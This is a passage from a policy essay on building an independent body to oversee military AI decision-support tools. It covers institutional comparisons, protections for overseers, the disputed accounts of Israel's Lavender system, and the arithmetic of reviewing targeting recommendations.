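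Congressional committees can do the most, if they choose to, because they write laws, control funding and can compel witnesses to appear. The defence authorisation act for 2025 required annual reports on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons, but not on software that advises people. The act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee its AI models. The team may become useful, but it would be part of the department it oversees.

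The British defence ministry's AI ethics advisory panel has a membership close to Sienknecht's proposal, drawn from universities, industry, civil society and the armed forces. A senior ministry official chairs the panel, which comments on policy but cannot approve or stop a project. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the ministry to publish more about the panel's work.

The table sets these institutions against the five functions of an oversight body.

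| Institution | Makes AI visible | Checks law and authority | Advises on institutional ties | Settles who answers | Monitors systems and skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian inspector-general | In intelligence agencies, mostly afterwards | Yes, for the agencies' conduct | Little | After the event | Checks compliance more than accuracy |
| Dutch prior review | Only if the request mentions it | Yes, before use, for intelligence powers | No | No | No |
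| Congressional committees | If they know to ask | Yes, through politics and legislation | Through hearings and budgets | After the event | Little |
| Pentagon inspector general | In audits | Yes, for law and department policy | In audits of contracts | After the event | In occasional audits |
| Pentagon test office | No | No | No | No | Tests large systems before full production |
| British ethics panel | No | Gives ethical advice on policy | General advice | General advice | No |

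None of these bodies follows a particular recommendation from the software to the cabinet while there is still time to question it, assigns duties for that recommendation in advance, or regularly tests whether analysts could still do the work without the software. A new body would be most useful doing these three things, and it could leave audits of ordinary contracts to the inspectors who already do them.

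### Appointment, money and access

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. A notice requirement is therefore weak protection if nobody can reinstate the dismissed official.

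Other countries involve more people in the choice. Australia's prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition before recommending an inspector-general. In the Netherlands, the lower house of parliament nominates members of the review commission, who serve for six years. An AI oversight body could use similar terms, with a few members leaving every second year so that no government could replace them all at once. Parliament would have to agree to any dismissal. This would make it harder to remove an incompetent member, which is one reason members should take tests of expertise.

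A government can also leave the members in place and take away their staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called the office redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. Its work probably overlapped to some extent with the individual services' own testing. But the office's legal duties stayed the same, and the department was buying more AI.

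Parliament could protect the body by setting its budget several years ahead and linking that budget to the number of systems and recommendations the body must examine. Without that link, a ministry could weaken oversight by buying more systems than the body has the money to examine.

A ministry that decides who may see secret material has another way to influence who oversees it, because it can delay a difficult member's clearance application until the member gives up. A separate vetting agency with a deadline and a right of appeal would reduce this risk. All members need clearance before the body starts work, because nobody can complete a background check during a 72-hour warning.

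The body should also have its own right of access to contractors. If it has to go through the ministry, an official who fears embarrassment can decide which questions reach the supplier. Australia's inspector-general can demand information from anyone who is likely to have it, inside or outside the agencies. Access to allies' systems is harder to secure, because no national law can compel a foreign intelligence service to open them. The Cove points out that Australian forces are still bound by Australian law when they fight beside allies. The body should therefore mark any part of a warning that comes from an ally's system and that it could not examine.

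An oversight body needs a way to report to parliament even when a minister is obstructive. American inspectors general can send an urgent report on a serious problem to the head of their agency, who must pass it to Congress within seven days, along with any comments from the agency. An AI oversight body could send such a report to a parliamentary committee within hours if a minister ordered a strike without addressing its concerns.

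Parliament then has to use what it receives. In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it accused of carrying drugs, and members of Congress asked for the full video of an attack in which a second strike had killed survivors of the first. Their requests were not enough, so Congress used the 2026 defence authorisation act to withhold a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the armed services committees receive unedited video of the strikes.

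### What officers and the army say about Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told an interviewer that an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war. Analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. In 2023 and 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of two systems used in the later war. The Gospel recommended buildings to attack. Lavender rated people, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

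Six unnamed officers described Lavender to Abraham. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. They also said that the army had approved wide use of the system after checking several hundred of its results by hand and finding about 90% correct. If the list did contain 37,000 people and 90% of them were marked correctly, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly.

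The army denies much of this. It has said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and says analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Assaad and Williams write that Israel has used Lavender with minimal human oversight. They follow the officers' account and do not mention the army's denial. The officers' account is detailed and comes from several people, but outsiders cannot check it against the army's records. The army's statement describes what analysts must do but does not establish how long they spent doing it. A log of when each analyst opened and approved each file would settle much of the dispute.

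In both accounts, a person approved the targets. Whether that approval was a real check depends on how much time and information the person had, as cep also argues. It says incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability can undermine human oversight of AI-enabled targeting even when that oversight meets a formal requirement.

### A hundred recommendations a day

Suppose an oversight body receives 100 recommendations a day, as many as Kochavi described, and spends 30 minutes on each:

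100 × 30 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 reviewer-hours

If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work in a shift, the body needs nine people on duty every day. Allowing for weekends, holidays and illness, it would have to employ about 14. At 20 seconds each, the same work would take:

100 × 20 seconds = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes

One person could finish it before the first meeting of the day. Half an hour may not be enough for a good review, but 20 seconds is too short to open a second source.

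Suppose the body has only four reviewers on duty, who can do 24 hours of work a day between them. At 30 minutes per review, they would get through 48 of the day's 100 recommendations and leave 52, so 364 would be waiting after a week. To keep up, they would have to cut each review to about 14 minutes. If the system began to produce 500 recommendations a day, they would have less than three minutes for each, and their reviews would become less careful without anyone ordering it.

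Armed forces are investing in this kind of acceleration. Britain is putting more than £1 billion into a "Digital Targeting Web" to connect sensors, platforms and weapons so that people can make and carry out targeting decisions faster. Erskine and Miller warn that faster decision cycles can reduce human oversight and give more weight to the machine's calculations. A ministry that orders such a system should have to estimate how many recommendations it will produce and pay for enough reviewers before switching it on.

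### Choosing when to review

The body can examine a system before anyone uses it, check a sample of its recommendations, review each one before anyone acts on it, or investigate afterwards. The table applies these methods to the 100 daily recommendations.

| Method | Reviewer time | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | None per recommendation | Can keep a bad system out of use | Cannot foresee every update or new situation |
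| Random sample of 10 | 5 hours a day | Measures the error rate | Most individual errors get through |
| Live review of all 100 | 50 hours a day | Can stop a particular mistake | Expensive, and becomes hasty when volume rises |
| Later review | As long as needed | Can compare the recommendation with what happened | Too late for anyone already dead |

Sampling is better for detecting an unreliable system than for preventing individual bad strikes. If a system makes 3,000 recommendations in a month and 10% are wrong, reviewers who sample 10 a day will find about 30 of the 300 errors. From that they can estimate an error rate of roughly 7% to 14%, so if the supplier had promised 2%, the body would know the rate was higher. But the reviewers would not have checked the other 270 or so wrong recommendations.

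The body could add live review for the most dangerous cases. If five of the day's recommendations posed a high risk to civilians, full reviews of those five and a random sample of ten others would take seven and a half hours, or two people's shifts. The body should choose the random cases itself. If it reviewed only the cases the software marked as dangerous, it would never find the dangerous ones the software had missed.

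Warnings of war are rare but may leave little time for review. The improved border system should raise only two or three false alarms a year, so the body could assign five reviewers to each alarm for half a day. A 72-hour deadline would leave enough time for this, but in ten minutes the reviewers could do little more than report what they already knew about the system's faults.

The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and might have only minutes to decide after a warning of incoming missiles. That leaves no room for an oversight body to act during the decision. As with automated self-defence, the body would have to do its work beforehand and afterwards.

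### Osoba's minimal standard and the cost of delay

Osoba proposes a minimal governance standard for military AI, adapted from private companies' practice. He thinks even a simple programme could help an organisation develop a culture of accountability by combining technical knowledge with practised judgement about disputed ideas such as fairness. In his brief for Erskine, he argues that technical explanations of opaque systems will not solve the problem of accountability.

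Companies that run such programmes typically keep a list of their AI systems, sort them by risk, name someone responsible for each, test the riskier ones and record incidents. A defence ministry could take these steps without waiting for a new law, and they would give an oversight body something to inspect. They are easier to adopt than a new regulator is to set up, but an organisation that applies them to itself can also quietly drop them.

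Osoba also imagines that governance could weaken deterrence. A state deters an attack by convincing its adversary that it will respond in time, and a slow review of AI advice might delay its decisions enough to make the adversary doubt that.

In the border case, suppose the neighbour needs 12 hours to seize and fortify a town. The government needs two hours to detect the attack, three to decide and five to move its troops, or ten hours in total. With a one-hour review, the troops still arrive in time, after 11 hours, but a three-hour review delays them to 13 hours, which is too late. If the neighbour knows this, it may expect to win before anyone can stop it.

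The scenario is hypothetical, and how much review would delay the response depends on when it takes place. Reviewing while the troops are moving adds nothing to the ten hours. The government can usually recall troops who are still on its own territory, so it could require review only before they fire the first shot. AI may also have saved more time than the review takes. If software cuts the analysis of satellite images from six hours to ten minutes, the government can add a one-hour review and still act faster than before.

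Haste can weaken deterrence too. A neighbouring state that expects a sudden strike based on a false alarm has a reason to attack first, and may be less likely to do so if it knows that someone checks the AI's recommendations. But an enemy that knows how the review works could set off dozens of alarms to exhaust the reviewers before a real attack. The body should practise for this, and should disclose that it has an emergency procedure but keep the details secret.

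Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulated nuclear crises, has argued more broadly against extra rules. According to War on the Rocks, he told a conference that AI will change the balance of power, and that it may sometimes be most responsible not to regulate beyond what the law already requires. He said an adversary with fewer scruples might otherwise gain a decisive advantage. This argument has some force against live review, but much less against an oversight body's other work. Testing systems in peacetime and training analysts don't slow decisions in a crisis, and an army that knows its software's faults is likely to fight better.

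### Capture, secrecy and box-ticking

The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can take the risk of trusting officials because elections, courts and divided powers give them some protection if the officials turn out to be dishonest or incompetent. Legal scholars who have applied this idea of institutionalised distrust to AI reduce his dozen principles to six. Overseers should:

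- justify what they do, with evidence that they are competent
- serve for limited periods
- make important decisions in groups
- have limited powers, with other institutions able to check them
- face appeals and legal accountability
- work as openly as they can

The ministry or its suppliers could capture the body. Auditors who want another contract have a reason to please the company they audit, and members from industry may hope to return there. Rotation weakens these ties but removes people who have just learned how the systems work. Six-year terms, followed by a temporary ban on working for a supplier, are a reasonable compromise. Parliament could also employ a second group of experts to repeat some of the body's tests, though they would need to be as capable as the body's own staff.

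Group decisions can reduce errors as well as corruption. Suppose each reviewer judges a warning correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three reviewers will be right about 78% of the time, and a vote of five about 84%. But if each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five will be right about 32% of the time, so adding reviewers makes decisions worse when each is usually wrong. The gain also disappears if all five rely on the same briefing from the supplier. Five people would need a combined 250 hours to spend 30 minutes each on all 100 targeting recommendations, so the body should use group votes only for warnings of war and decisions about whole systems.

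Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, cites OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public. The committee did not prevent the company from adding mental-health features to its chatbot, although former employees and others had urged caution. A defence body would often have stronger reasons for secrecy than a company, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell whether anyone had listened to it.

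Just Security recommends several layers of accountability, including independent boards, academic laboratories and civil-society watchdogs. Most of these groups could not see a classified warning, but they could test the public version of a model that the ministry uses and compare the results with the ministry's general claims. The body could publish how many systems it had refused, how often ministers had rejected its advice and how well its own members had done in tests, all without revealing intelligence sources. It should also disclose whether it uses AI to help with its reviews.

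A ministry that thinks the body has wrongly withdrawn a system should be able to appeal to a court that can hear secret evidence, as the Dutch intelligence services can. An analyst whose warning the body has ignored should be able to take it to parliament. The people most affected by a mistaken strike will usually live in another country and may never learn that AI played a part, so appeals will do little for them unless an insider brings one.

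The last danger is that the body will become a formality, as the Nimrod's safety assessment did. DKI APCSS attributes any accountability gap from AI to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, and warns against treating legal compliance as a substitute for judgement. Relying on a body that always finds the paperwork in order could be one of those choices.

Ben Green, an American researcher who surveyed policies on human oversight of algorithms, concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. He suggested that a public institution should have to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. For the border system, outsiders could test the whole body as well as its individual members. They could give it 20 warnings, ten of them with a serious hidden fault, and its usual time to review them. If it missed most of the faults, or objected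 to nearly all the sound warnings, the ministry should not be allowed to tell parliament that an independent body had checked the system.
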